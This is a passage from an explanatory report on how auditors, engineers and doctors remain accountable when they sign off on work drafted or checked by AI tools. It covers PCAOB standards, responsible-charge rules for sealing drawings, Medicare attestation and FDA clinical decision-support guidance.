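Before the firm can release its opinion, **a second partner** from outside the team must approve it. AS 1220 calls this the engagement quality review. The second partner examines the team's most important judgments, questions the partner in charge and reads selected documents, without repeating the tests. The two partners at least do different jobs, whereas the five lawyers in the *Lexos* case each relied on someone else to check the same citations. But the second partner works mostly from a file the team prepared, so he may not notice a problem the team overlooked.

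In the United States, the audit opinion is signed in the firm's name. The PCAOB considered requiring partners to sign in their own names, but firms objected, partly because they feared more lawsuits. Since 2017, firms have instead named the partner on Form AP, a public filing separate from the opinion. British law requires the partner in charge to sign in her own name on behalf of the firm. Researchers have studied whether such signatures make partners more careful.

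### The officers' certificates

The company's chief executive and chief financial officer must also sign. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that created the PCAOB, requires them to certify every annual and quarterly report. Both state that they have reviewed the report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood and presents the company's finances fairly. They also accept responsibility for the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its accounts, and certify that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers. Each officer must sign personally and cannot use a power of attorney to have someone else sign.

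Section 906 adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who signs it knowing that the report does not meet the section's requirements can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the violation is wilful.

The chief executive of the pump maker can't know firsthand whether its Brazilian subsidiary made the sales it reported. Many companies therefore use sub-certifications, internal statements in which managers vouch for their own part of the figures. The accountant in charge in Brazil signs for the Brazilian books, and the regional director signs partly because the accountant did. The law does not require these statements, and the top officers remain responsible, but the statements give them a reason to believe the numbers and a record of whom to ask about them.

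A chain like this can also pass one unchecked result upwards. If the accountant in Brazil signs because an AI tool reported no discrepancies, every signature above hers depends partly on that report, and the chief executive may not know that anyone used AI.

The first chief executive to stand trial under section 906 was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. Five of its former finance chiefs pleaded guilty. Scrushy's defence was that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a civil case later held him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion. An officer's ignorance can protect her from a criminal conviction, which weakens her reason to ask questions. The certificate counters this incentive by also requiring her to vouch for the internal controls that are supposed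 to bring problems to her attention.

AI makes it harder for an officer to certify a company's controls, because she cannot evaluate controls over a tool she doesn't know about. *Audit Committee Insights* (2026), a newsletter from the American audit profession's Center for Audit Quality, warns of "invisible AI" inside ordinary accounting software and of employees who use tools the company never approved.

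The SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, said on December 3, 2026 that managers cannot pass responsibility for the accounts to the companies that supply their AI, according to a Chinese news report, 观点新媒体's *美国SEC警示财报AI风险 管理层责任不得转移技术供应商* (2026). He called relying on AI too much a failure of human accountability. He also said that companies should review more heavily while a system's reliability remains unproven, and that people must still oversee the system even if they later stop verifying each output as it appears. This allows less checking as evidence of reliability accumulates, much as the American Bar Association's opinion does for lawyers. Hohl's version covers the whole system, including its design and monitoring, so an officer could not justify signing merely by citing a good test result from the vendor.

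### When software tests every transaction

Auditors sample because people are too slow to check every record, but software can examine all two million invoices. In *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), a speech to an advisory group, a PCAOB board member described firms using AI to assess complete sets of journal entries, the bookkeeping records that move amounts between accounts.

An auditor who tests every item eliminates sampling risk but can still miss a material misstatement by applying the wrong test or failing to recognize an error. The PCAOB's sampling standard calls this nonsampling risk. Testing "100% of transactions" also covers only the transactions in the company's records, so it won't reveal a debt that nobody recorded.

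The strength of the evidence for an unflagged item depends on how the software checked it. If a program matches each invoice to an order, a shipping record and a customer payment, an invoice that passes has direct evidence behind it, probably more than most invoices had when the team examined only 60. But that evidence is only as reliable as the documents, and a dishonest manager could forge orders and shipping records that match.

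Many AI tools give each journal entry a risk score based on features such as its size, its timing and how unusual it is, and people investigate the entries with the highest scores. An entry for a sale that never took place can still get a low score if it resembles ordinary entries.

According to the SEC's 2003 complaint, HealthSouth's accountants knew that the auditors questioned additions to a facility's equipment only above a certain amount, so they kept the false additions below it. A tool that scored every entry would have checked these small additions too, and it might have flagged how many similar ones there were. But a risk score also has a threshold, and staff could learn how to keep entries below it. Because the fraud lasted for years and involved many facilities, a tool that learned from the company's own past records might also have treated the false entries as normal.

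Under the board's evidence standard, AS 1105, an auditor who picks particular items to examine, for instance because they look risky, cannot project the results onto the rest. If a team investigates 400 high-scoring entries and finds nothing wrong, it can draw a conclusion only about those 400. The 60 invoices supported a conclusion about two million because they were selected at random.

The PCAOB addressed some of these problems in amendments on "technology-assisted analysis" adopted in June 2024. They apply to financial years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, so most companies will have their first full-year audits under them in early 2027. They require an auditor who uses one procedure for several purposes to make sure that it achieves each of them. For example, if a team uses risk scores to decide where to look and also counts them as evidence that the sales figure is right,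 it has to show why a low score supports that figure. It doesn't have to show this if it uses the scores only to decide where to look and relies on other tests for its conclusion about sales.

When a team follows up the items it picks out, the amendments also require it to consider whether those items point to a misstatement, a weakness in the company's controls or a risk it had not identified.

A customer's order or a bank statement comes from outside the company, but the auditor often gets an electronic copy from the company's own system, where someone could have altered it. The auditor must now also evaluate whether such information is reliable, which includes understanding where it came from and how the company handled it. The PCAOB (2025) followed a policy statement on this requirement with worked examples, which suggests that firms found it hard to apply. The requirement matters for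 AI tools because a program that compares two files altered to match will report that they agree.

MindBridge, which sells risk-scoring software to auditors, argues that the amendments leave the main question open. In its response to the PCAOB's consultation on strategic priorities, it said that nobody had settled "the evidentiary status of below-threshold scores", or how auditors should choose the threshold. MindBridge would benefit commercially if low scores counted as strong evidence, but its complaint is plausible because the amendments require auditors to evaluate their evidence without specifying how much evidence a low score provides.

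A team can test a random sample of unflagged entries by hand without waiting for a ruling. The sample's size depends on how much error the team could accept. If the sample turns up few errors, the team has evidence about the unflagged entries that does not depend on the tool's scores. Random sampling therefore remains useful when software examines every entry, although its purpose changes from testing the accounts to testing the tool.

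### Who has to understand the tool

Several people each need to understand part of an AI tool, though the PCAOB's standards don't assign that task to any one person. The firm decides whether to approve the tool, the team chooses the data and settings, and the partner judges how much weight to give the results. The partner can bring in a specialist under AS 1210 but must still decide whether the specialist's work supports the audit opinion.

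A 2024 report by the PCAOB's staff described how firms used generative AI, mostly for modest tasks such as writing first drafts of memos and searching internal guidance. Supervisors should "apply the same level of diligence" to work done with AI as to work done without it, according to the report as quoted by Going Concern, an accounting news site. But the same diligence may catch fewer errors in work done with AI. A supervisor who knows a trainee knows roughly what he gets wrong and can ask him how he reached a figure. An AI tool can also explain a figure on request, but the explanation may not describe how it produced the figure.

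In November 2025, George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, asked how auditors should validate AI outputs and keep human judgment central, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Acting Chair Urges Shared Definition of Audit Quality* (2025). He cited a survey in which 21% of firms already used generative AI, and mentioned academic work on a possible "one-click audit". In such an audit, the partner's review might be the only human work left, and she would have no junior staff to question.

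Over time, fewer people may also be able to do the reviewing. In its older standards, the board expected new auditors to learn by doing work that more experienced people supervised and reviewed. Matching invoices to shipping records is dull, but it teaches trainees what real invoices look like and what mistakes companies make in them. If software does all of this work, firms will have to find another way to train the partners who will later sign for it.

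The firm is mainly responsible for approving tools. The PCAOB's new quality control standard, QC 1000, takes effect on December 15, 2026 and covers firms' technology as well as their people. The CAQ reports that the board also plans to focus its inspections more on firms' quality control. A partner can't realistically test a tool's error rate on each audit, so it makes sense for the firm to test it once, centrally. But she still needs to know whether the firm tested it on data similar to her client's.

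### Where the American and British regulators stand

In November 2026 the PCAOB had no proposal for an AI standard. Its public agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists a research project on data and technology. The staff also plans to write guidance on how a company's use of "super intelligence" affects its audit, and on auditors' own use of it. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's new name for AI, as Alois (2026) explains in *SEC And AI*. A separate project on fraud may also cover new technology.

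For now, auditors have to apply standards that the PCAOB wrote for teams of people. When the board asked for comments on its priorities in spring 2026, dozens of letters put AI near the top, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026), and auditors asked for guidance on the tools they were adopting. In June the board began letting firms put questions to its staff. The answers are informal, and the board does not plan to publish the requests, though it may publish guidance on common ones, according to its update in the newsletter with Wu's *Report of the President* (2026). A firm could presumably ask what a low risk score proves, but other firms might never see the answer.

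The board member who spoke in 2025 argued that vague standards do harm. If firms can't tell how inspectors will treat an AI procedure, they may return to manual methods that are less effective but easier to defend. They have reason to, because inspectors can criticize a firm for a procedure it can't justify in its file. The board member gave no figures to show that manual methods are less effective, and their relative effectiveness will vary with the tool and the task. The current chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to strengthen accounting but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job (Hood, 2026, *PCAOB's Logothetis*).

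The American Institute of CPAs, a professional body that writes the standards for audits of private companies, issued guidance before the PCAOB. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a practice aid from October 2026 that covers the same two subjects as the PCAOB's planned guidance. The aid advises auditors to find out early in an audit how much the company relies on AI, including in other parts of the business that feed into the accounts.

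Britain's Financial Reporting Council had published guidance more than a year earlier, in June 2025. It used a hypothetical AI tool as an example and explained what auditors should document about such tools. Like the American plans, it added no new duties and left the partner responsible for the opinion. Its advantage is that a firm can compare its files with the example before an inspector reviews them.

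The council also reviewed how Britain's six largest audit firms approve new tools. The firms had procedures for certifying a tool before teams could use it, but they did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality. A partner at one of those firms would have known that her employer had approved the software, but probably not what share of real errors it found.

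## Sealing engineering drawings

American states generally let an engineer seal drawings only if she had responsible charge of the work, which means that she directed the design as it developed. An engineer who learned about a bridge mainly from a file her team prepared, as an audit partner learns about a company's accounts, might therefore have no right to seal the drawings. If software generates the design, the engineer has to work out what directing it involves.

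A seal is a stamp, now often a digital image, that identifies a licensed engineer. Each state has a board that licenses engineers and can discipline them. The boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which publishes a Model Law for states to copy.

### Directing the design

According to *Responsible Charge*, a position statement from the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the Model Law requires the engineer to control the work directly and supervise it in person. NSPE, a membership body, has a stricter definition of its own. The engineer must take an active part "from conception to completion" and must either make the engineering decisions herself or direct and control the people who make them. Reviewing already prepared drawings without involvement in the design does not count.

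Under NSPE's definition, an engineer who recalculated every beam in a finished design and found no mistakes would still not have been in responsible charge. A finished drawing omits much of the information and reasoning behind the design. A reviewer can check that a foundation suits the soil strength printed on the drawing, but she can't see from it that the soil sample came from the wrong end of the site or that the designer rejected a safer layout to save money.

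NSPE cannot take away anyone's licence, so the state rules matter more in practice. North Carolina's is unusually concrete. According to Evans (2026), in *Rules of Professional Conduct*, a presentation for the state's licensing board, an engineer in responsible charge must:

- directly control and supervise the work she certifies, and have full professional knowledge of it
- have and use the authority to change, reject or approve the work throughout its development
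- know the project's scope, needs, limits and special requirements personally
- be capable of answering questions about the engineering decisions
- accept full responsibility, and keep the calculations, drawings and other records

If the board doubts that she was in charge, she has to prove it.

Tripp (2024), the board's lawyer, explained that until May 2024 a North Carolina engineer could have responsible charge only over her own employees. Software could hardly have counted as an employee. The current list concerns her control over the work, so an AI tool fits it more easily, whether or not the board had AI in mind.

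Some states let an engineer seal another licensed professional's work after reviewing it. The Utah statute reproduced by Counsel Stack allows this for plans that another licensed engineer or architect partly prepared, if the sealing engineer identifies the portion she is responsible for and reviews it thoroughly. An AI tool has no licence, so this provision would not cover its drawings.

### The Hyatt Regency walkways

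On July 17, 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City. The collapse killed 114 people and injured at least 186. It began at a steel connection that the engineers had expected the fabricator to design, while the fabricator thought the engineers had already designed it.

Jack Gillum ran the structural engineering firm, and his seal was on the drawings. His employee Daniel Duncan was in charge of the project. In the original design, six steel rods hung from the roof and passed through the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor walkway below, supporting each walkway separately. The fabricator, Havens Steel, had trouble making this design and proposed two sets of rods, with the lower walkway hanging from the upper one. The connections on the upper walkway then had to carry the weight of both walkways.

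Duncan approved the change without doing the necessary calculations. When a technician in his firm questioned it, Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He also assured an architect that it was safe. Federal investigators later found that the original connection had 60% of the strength the building code required, and that the changed connection, which carried twice the load, had 31%.

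Missouri's licensing board revoked both men's licences and the firm's certificate, and the Missouri Court of Appeals upheld this in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). Duncan testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections, but his drawings did not say so and omitted load figures Havens would have needed. Havens treated the connections as finished and produced shop drawings, the detailed plans for making the steel parts. The engineers approved these without checking the connection. The court noted that the original faults might not have been critical if someone had reviewed the shop drawings properly.

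The engineers argued that the profession customarily relied on fabricators for such connections. The court called evidence of custom irrelevant because the statute was clear. An engineer who sealed any plan was responsible for the whole project unless he disclaimed specific documents in writing, and Gillum had disclaimed nothing. Only the legislature could let engineers pass this responsibility to fabricators. The court also rejected Gillum's argument that he could not answer for Havens's staff because he had no authority over them. Under a statute like Missouri's, an engineer who let an AI tool design the connections could not defend herself by showing that every other firm did the same.

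The court held that Gillum could not delegate his responsibility, although the statute let unlicensed staff do engineering work under a licensed engineer's supervision. The state commission that heard the case faulted him for neither reviewing a crucial drawing nor making sure that someone else had. The court added that the engineers could have been disciplined even if the walkways had never fallen, because they breached their duty when their design went into the building.

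### An AI-drafted report and AI-drafted plans

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on invented cases and addressed AI in Case 24-2, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*. In the case, an environmental engineer was responsible for writing a report on a groundwater contaminant and designing changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts had retired. The engineer used AI for a first draft of both the report and the plans, with a drafting tool that was new to the market and that the engineer had never used.

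The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles and searching the web for copied phrases. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. The client then found misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. The engineer was competent and had checked the text, but had uploaded the client's confidential information without permission and had left out technical citations.
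2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Failing to keep responsible charge of the tool and its output before sealing the plans was.
3. The engineer had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, but engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a significant part.

The third conclusion is hard to reconcile with the board's own discussion, in which it said that AI had shaped the documents enough to warrant disclosure under the duty to give credit.

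For the second conclusion, the board relied partly on its Case 90-6, a decision on computer-aided drafting and design from about 35 years earlier. In that case, it decided that engineers could seal drawings made with such software, whether they prepared the drawings themselves or directed other engineers who did. It also warned that the software could become "a crutch or substitute for judgement", and mentioned AI as the next development.

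The board then compared AI with an engineering intern. An engineer who gives an intern a problem should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, question the intern's work, and accept it only once she understands it and it meets professional standards. The engineer in the case had skipped these steps for the plans. The comparison is useful, but an engineer learns an intern's weaknesses over months of working together, and this engineer knew nothing about the weaknesses of the drafting tool.

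The board's treatment of the report is harder to reconcile with NSPE's definition. It said the report stayed under the engineer's direction and control because the engineer had reviewed, cross-checked and adjusted it, all after the AI had drafted it. Yet later in the same opinion, the board quoted the rule that reviewing documents after they are prepared is not enough. One explanation is that the engineer took part from the start by monitoring the site for over a year, gathering the material and refining the prompts. The board didn't say this, though, and it never decided whether an equally thorough check of the plans would have been enough.

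### What the engineer would have to do

*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, 2025) gives the clearest official instructions. It applies the state's responsible-charge rule to AI. The rule would apply, for example, to an engineer who wants an AI tool to design a footbridge over a creek in a public park.

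Before the tool starts, the engineer confirms that she is competent to design this type of bridge without it. The guidelines say she should not use AI to take on work outside her competence. She verifies the survey, the soil data and the flood levels herself, because the guidelines allow only inputs that a licensee has checked. She decides which loads and which edition of the building code apply, and which types of bridge the tool should compare. It would also be sensible to test the tool on two or three bridges whose correct designs she already knows.

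While the design develops, the engineer reviews each important choice before the tool builds on it: where the supports go, what material to use, and how the weight travels from the deck to the ground. She looks at the options the tool rejected as well as the one it recommends. Someone recalculates every connection or load that changes, even if the change looks minor. The engineer keeps dated records of the data she supplied, the tool's output, and what she changed or rejected.

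Before sealing the drawings, the engineer checks the critical members and connections with calculations that do not come from the AI tool. She also goes through the code's requirements one by one and looks for each in the drawings, because reading the drawings alone would not reveal a missing handrail. Afterward, she must still review the fabricator's shop drawings and any changes during construction, which the Hyatt engineers failed to do properly.

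North Carolina also expects her to be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program". Read strictly, this would rule out a design that the tool found by searching through thousands of shapes, since no engineer could repeat the search by hand, and engineers would lose much of what AI can offer in design. A looser reading might only require her to confirm the finished shape's strength with ordinary structural software. That would come close to the after-the-fact review that NSPE rejects, unless she had also directed the earlier choices. The guidelines do not specify which reading is right.

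### Whether approving the main choices is enough

An AI tool might finish the footbridge design in ten minutes, too quickly for anyone to supervise in the ordinary sense. The obvious remedy is to make the tool stop at certain points for the engineer's approval. Some scalable oversight methods similarly break work into steps that a person can judge.

Florida's rule gives this the most support. The state's licensing board explains in a training manual (FBPE, 2015) that an engineer may make decisions personally or review and approve proposed decisions "prior to their implementation, including the consideration of alternatives", so the idea doesn't have to be hers. But Florida also lists decisions that the engineer must make when public safety is at stake, including which alternatives to investigate and which design standards and materials to use. A tool that offers her one finished truss design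 to approve has already made some of those decisions.

If the tool chooses the stopping points and requests the engineer's input on only the twelve of 300 design choices it rates as important, she never sees the other 288. She could instead set the stopping points herself, for instance by requiring a pause at every connection whose failure would bring down the bridge.

The Hyatt case shows that approval can fail even when the engineer is consulted before construction. The fabricator proposed the rod change to Duncan before anyone built it, and the technician also asked him about it. Duncan had the authority to refuse and the training to see the danger, and the building code specified the strength that the connection needed, but he approved the change without a calculation.

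Staged approval would therefore probably satisfy Florida's rule, and perhaps North Carolina's, if the engineer chooses the stopping points, considers real alternatives and sees a calculation before approving anything that affects safety. An engineer who only sets constraints at the start and reviews the result at the end has a much weaker case, because the tool makes every decision in between. Watching the work progress may not be enough. In NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification Plan Stamping*, an engineer had monitored a design's progress and knew who had done each part, but "reasonable questions about design responsibility" remained.

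Florida and North Carolina test responsible charge partly by whether the engineer can answer questions about her decisions. For the footbridge, someone might ask her why she chose steel, or what would happen if one support settled by an inch. An engineer who had never considered these questions used to have trouble bluffing, but now the AI tool could supply good answers the night before a hearing. A dated record of what she rejected and why would therefore be better evidence than her answers.

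### Licensing boards and CIBSE on AI

In *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees*, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors (2024) treated AI as another software tool. The board said engineers should review AI output for completeness and accuracy, and it thought its existing rules were adequate. North Carolina's July 2025 guidelines are much more demanding and include supervision of work in progress.

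NCEES adopted a national position statement on AI in 2025. It calls for independent checks of AI output before anyone uses it and urges state boards to write their own rules. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but told them that it was not Idaho law. In Canada, PEGNL, the regulator for Newfoundland and Labrador, issued its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* in May 2026.

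*Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993), a rule in the Florida Administrative Code, holds engineers responsible for the results of any software they use. Raybon, the executive director of Florida's board, has nevertheless asked whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Florida's test for responsible charge uses almost the same words, so her doubt applies directly to staged approval.

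Boards also face seals that no engineer applied. According to NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), many states have reported more suspected fraud, some of it through websites where customers hire a supposed professional to seal their plans. Evans adds that people have used AI to forge documents. An NCEES committee proposed that the Model Law define a seal as representing that the professional is "in responsible control of the sealed document", with a vote set for August 2026. The committee conceded that clearer definitions would not stop the forgers.

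In Britain, the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers (CIBSE) published a position statement on AI in November 2026. It covers the opportunities, risks and safeguards, according to Traviss (2026) in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*, and CIBSE says it sets out principles for responsible adoption. The working group that developed it included engineers, architects, an AI lawyer and people from AI start-ups. Like NSPE's opinions, the statement is professional guidance and does not change the law.

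The ordinary rules on responsible charge already allow American boards to discipline an engineer who seals AI-generated plans that she did not direct, but the boards first have to find out. Evans reports that in North Carolina, members of the public brought 47% of engineering cases and other engineers brought 21%. A homeowner may complain about a cracked wall, but if the wall is sound, she has no way of knowing that the engineer sealed the plans without looking at them.

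## Countersigning clinical work

An engineer who seals a drawing always certifies the same thing, that she directed the design. A hospital doctor may sign dozens of documents a day, and what she certifies varies. She may be vouching that she was in the room, that she looked at a scan, that a note describes a visit accurately, or that a treatment is unnecessary. AI can now draft all of these documents, but how much it can help her check them depends on what she is certifying.

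### What doctors sign for

When a resident (a doctor still in training) delivers part of a service, Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, generally pays the senior doctor, or teaching physician, only if she is present during the "key portion" of the service (42 CFR 415.172, *Physician fee schedule payment for services of teaching physicians*, 2011). The record must identify the service, the teaching physician's part in it and whether she was physically there, according to *Teaching Physicians*, guidance from Palmetto GBA, a company that processes Medicare claims.

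This attestation certifies that the doctor was present and participated. A doctor who was at the bedside can therefore sign it truthfully even if the resident reached a wrong diagnosis, but correcting the diagnosis from the resident's notes without seeing the patient is usually not enough. Engineers face a similar rule when they review a finished design they did not direct.

Medicare has become less strict about who writes the attestation. According to an older fact sheet, AAPC's *Guidelines for Teaching Physicians, Interns, and Residents*, teaching physicians had to document their presence personally because a resident's note was not enough. FindLaw's 2025 text of the regulation cross-references a second rule that lets the physician review and sign notes by residents, nurses or other team members, including notes about her own presence, so her signature may be all she adds to the record.

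Medicare also accepts a "macro", a command that inserts ready-made text, if the physician adds it herself. It does not accept a record in which both she and the resident used only macros, because one of them has to describe the specific patient on that date. AI weakens that safeguard because it can write a different, specific-sounding paragraph for every patient.

A radiologist who signs a report certifies that it is her own reading of the images. When a resident drafts the report, Medicare's claims manual requires the senior radiologist to state that she personally reviewed both the image and the draft, and that she agrees with the draft or has edited it. Medicare does not pay if she merely countersigns. Under the same approach, software could draft a report, but the radiologist would still have to review the images herself before signing. This leaves open whether she should look at the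 images before the draft. The order matters because a radiologist who starts with the draft may look mainly for what it mentions.

**Visit notes** are different because the signer witnessed the events. Many doctors use AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note. Medicare treats the doctor's signature as her confirmation that the note adequately documents the care, even if a scribe wrote it. She can notice that the draft leaves out the patient's chest pain, which a later reader of the note could not. But she is checking against her memory, and if she signs twenty-five notes in the evening, she may well approve a record of a normal heart examination that she never performed. A clinic that deletes the recording before she signs removes her best evidence, which could settle any doubt.

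Health insurers often decide whether a treatment is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows them to use AI in this review but forbids the software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that. The reviewer must consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. The software may not base its conclusions solely on data about groups of patients. California law also requires the insurer to give the treating doctor the name and telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial.

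The law does not stop an insurer from letting software approve requests with nobody signing. This asymmetry is sensible, since a mistaken approval mainly costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can deprive a patient of treatment. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and reporters had already described doctors at the insurer Cigna signing denials in bulk without opening the files. A reviewer who did that under SB 1120 would break the law, but the insurer's log might look the same as if she had read everything. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, adopted a similar position in 2026. It opposes autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

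### When a doctor's review keeps software unregulated

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain software that advises clinicians, partly on the ground that a clinician can check the advice. The current guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains the four conditions, all of which a product must meet:

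1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or advises a health professional. Software that advises patients is a device.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its advice independently, so that she does not rely primarily on that advice.

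For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how it performed in testing. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and report any missing information. One of the FDA's examples is a product that lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the practice guidelines behind the list and describes how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria. A doctor could follow that reasoning and reject a treatment that didn't fit.

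The test depends on what the software is meant to let doctors do, so a product does not become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation without opening the explanation. The maker of a product that fails the test can still sell it under the FDA's device rules, which for riskier products usually means showing the agency evidence first. In effect, the law accepts a doctor's ability to check the advice in place of the regulator's own check, without requiring anyone to measure how often doctors do it.

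In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave a single specific recommendation, or a risk score for a particular disease, generally counted as a device. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the product meets the other conditions. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* counts this among three main changes. The FDA's examples include software that recommends a specific antibiotic after considering the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The statute has not changed, so the agency could withdraw this leniency.

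The change makes the doctor's review more important and probably harder to do well. She has to choose from a list of five antibiotics, but she can simply agree if the software suggests only one. The FDA expects her to review, revise and finalise some of these outputs, and it warns about automation bias in the same document.

The FDA is less lenient about urgent decisions. A tool that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease may qualify for lenient treatment, but one that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours does not. The FDA reasons that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The National Law Review notes that many health care settings could count as time-critical. Under Rule 11, courts can excuse a lawyer for checking less because of a deadline, whereas the FDA treats a doctor's lack of time as a reason to regulate the software.

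Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the exemption, no matter how well it explains its output. The FDA might choose not to regulate a tool that summarises a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis, but a tool that finds the abnormality itself is a device.

### Replacing one of two mammogram readers

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could make the second reading unnecessary for most women. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

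Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

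The researchers then counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Some grow quickly after the screening, and others are cancers that the readers missed.

| | One or two readers with AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
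| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the same measure as recall. In the AI group, screening found 338 of about 420 cancers, and the other 82 or so were interval cancers. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the readers correctly cleared. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) gives the earlier results as 44% less reading and 29% more cancers detected.

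Each group had about 53,000 women. The AI group had about 8,200 more readings than women, so at least 84% of those women had a single reading.

The trial mainly tested whether the new arrangement missed more cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept it if they could rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers. They observed a 12% fall, with a confidence interval from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial narrowly met its standard. ecancer reported that AI-supported screening "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. That overstates the result, because chance could easily explain a difference of that size.

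The gain in cancers found at screening is much clearer, but its value is less certain. Radiologists found 76 more cancers in the AI group, while interval cancers fell by only about 11. The next screening might have caught many of the other additional cancers early enough, and some might never have caused harm. Gommers and colleagues did find fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), but they presented these differences as descriptive, without claiming statistical proof.

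MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can drop a required second reading for low-scoring mammograms. It is one of the few studies that removed a human check at random and then followed the patients to see what had been missed. The trial doesn't show that the programme could drop the first reading, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram. The software also did two jobs, sorting the mammograms and marking suspicious areas, and the trial cannot separate their effects. A hospital that used only the sorting might get a worse result.

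American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have less to gain from MASAI's approach, which still kept a human reader. Federal rules require a physician to interpret each mammogram and the report to name that physician.

### Eye screening without a specialist's signature

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, but regular eye examinations catch the damage while it is still treatable. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, the first AI system to give a screening result for this disease without a clinician interpreting the images. A worker in an ordinary doctor's office photographs the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being tested again in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

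The FDA limited the system to detecting diabetic eye disease in people with diabetes who are 22 or over and have no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease. The system could therefore correctly report no diabetic eye disease in a patient who has glaucoma, which an ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might have noticed.

The company's trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites and compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had better images. The software detected 87% of the patients with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 91% of the rest. Both figures exceeded targets set before the trial.

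Whether that is acceptable depends on what would happen without the software. Many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist. In a later randomised trial with 164 young people, everyone offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while only 22% of those referred to a specialist had an examination within six months. Even a specialist who missed nothing would have found less disease overall, because most of the patients referred to one were not examined in that time.

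The FDA has since cleared competing systems, and American doctors have had a billing code for autonomous eye screening since 2021. No person does the reading, but the maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability for the software's performance and carries malpractice insurance. The AMA has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept this kind of liability. The doctor who orders the test must still use it on the right patients and act on a positive result.

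### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah began a pilot meant to let AI renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The company involved, Doctronic, has a 12-month agreement with the state (Deseret News, 2026). Patients confirm that they are in Utah, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks them clinical questions.

The AI can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, rules out new prescriptions, controlled or addictive drugs, and changes to treatment. About 190 common drugs are eligible, including psychiatric medicines and birth control, but the company left out all drugs that patients inject.

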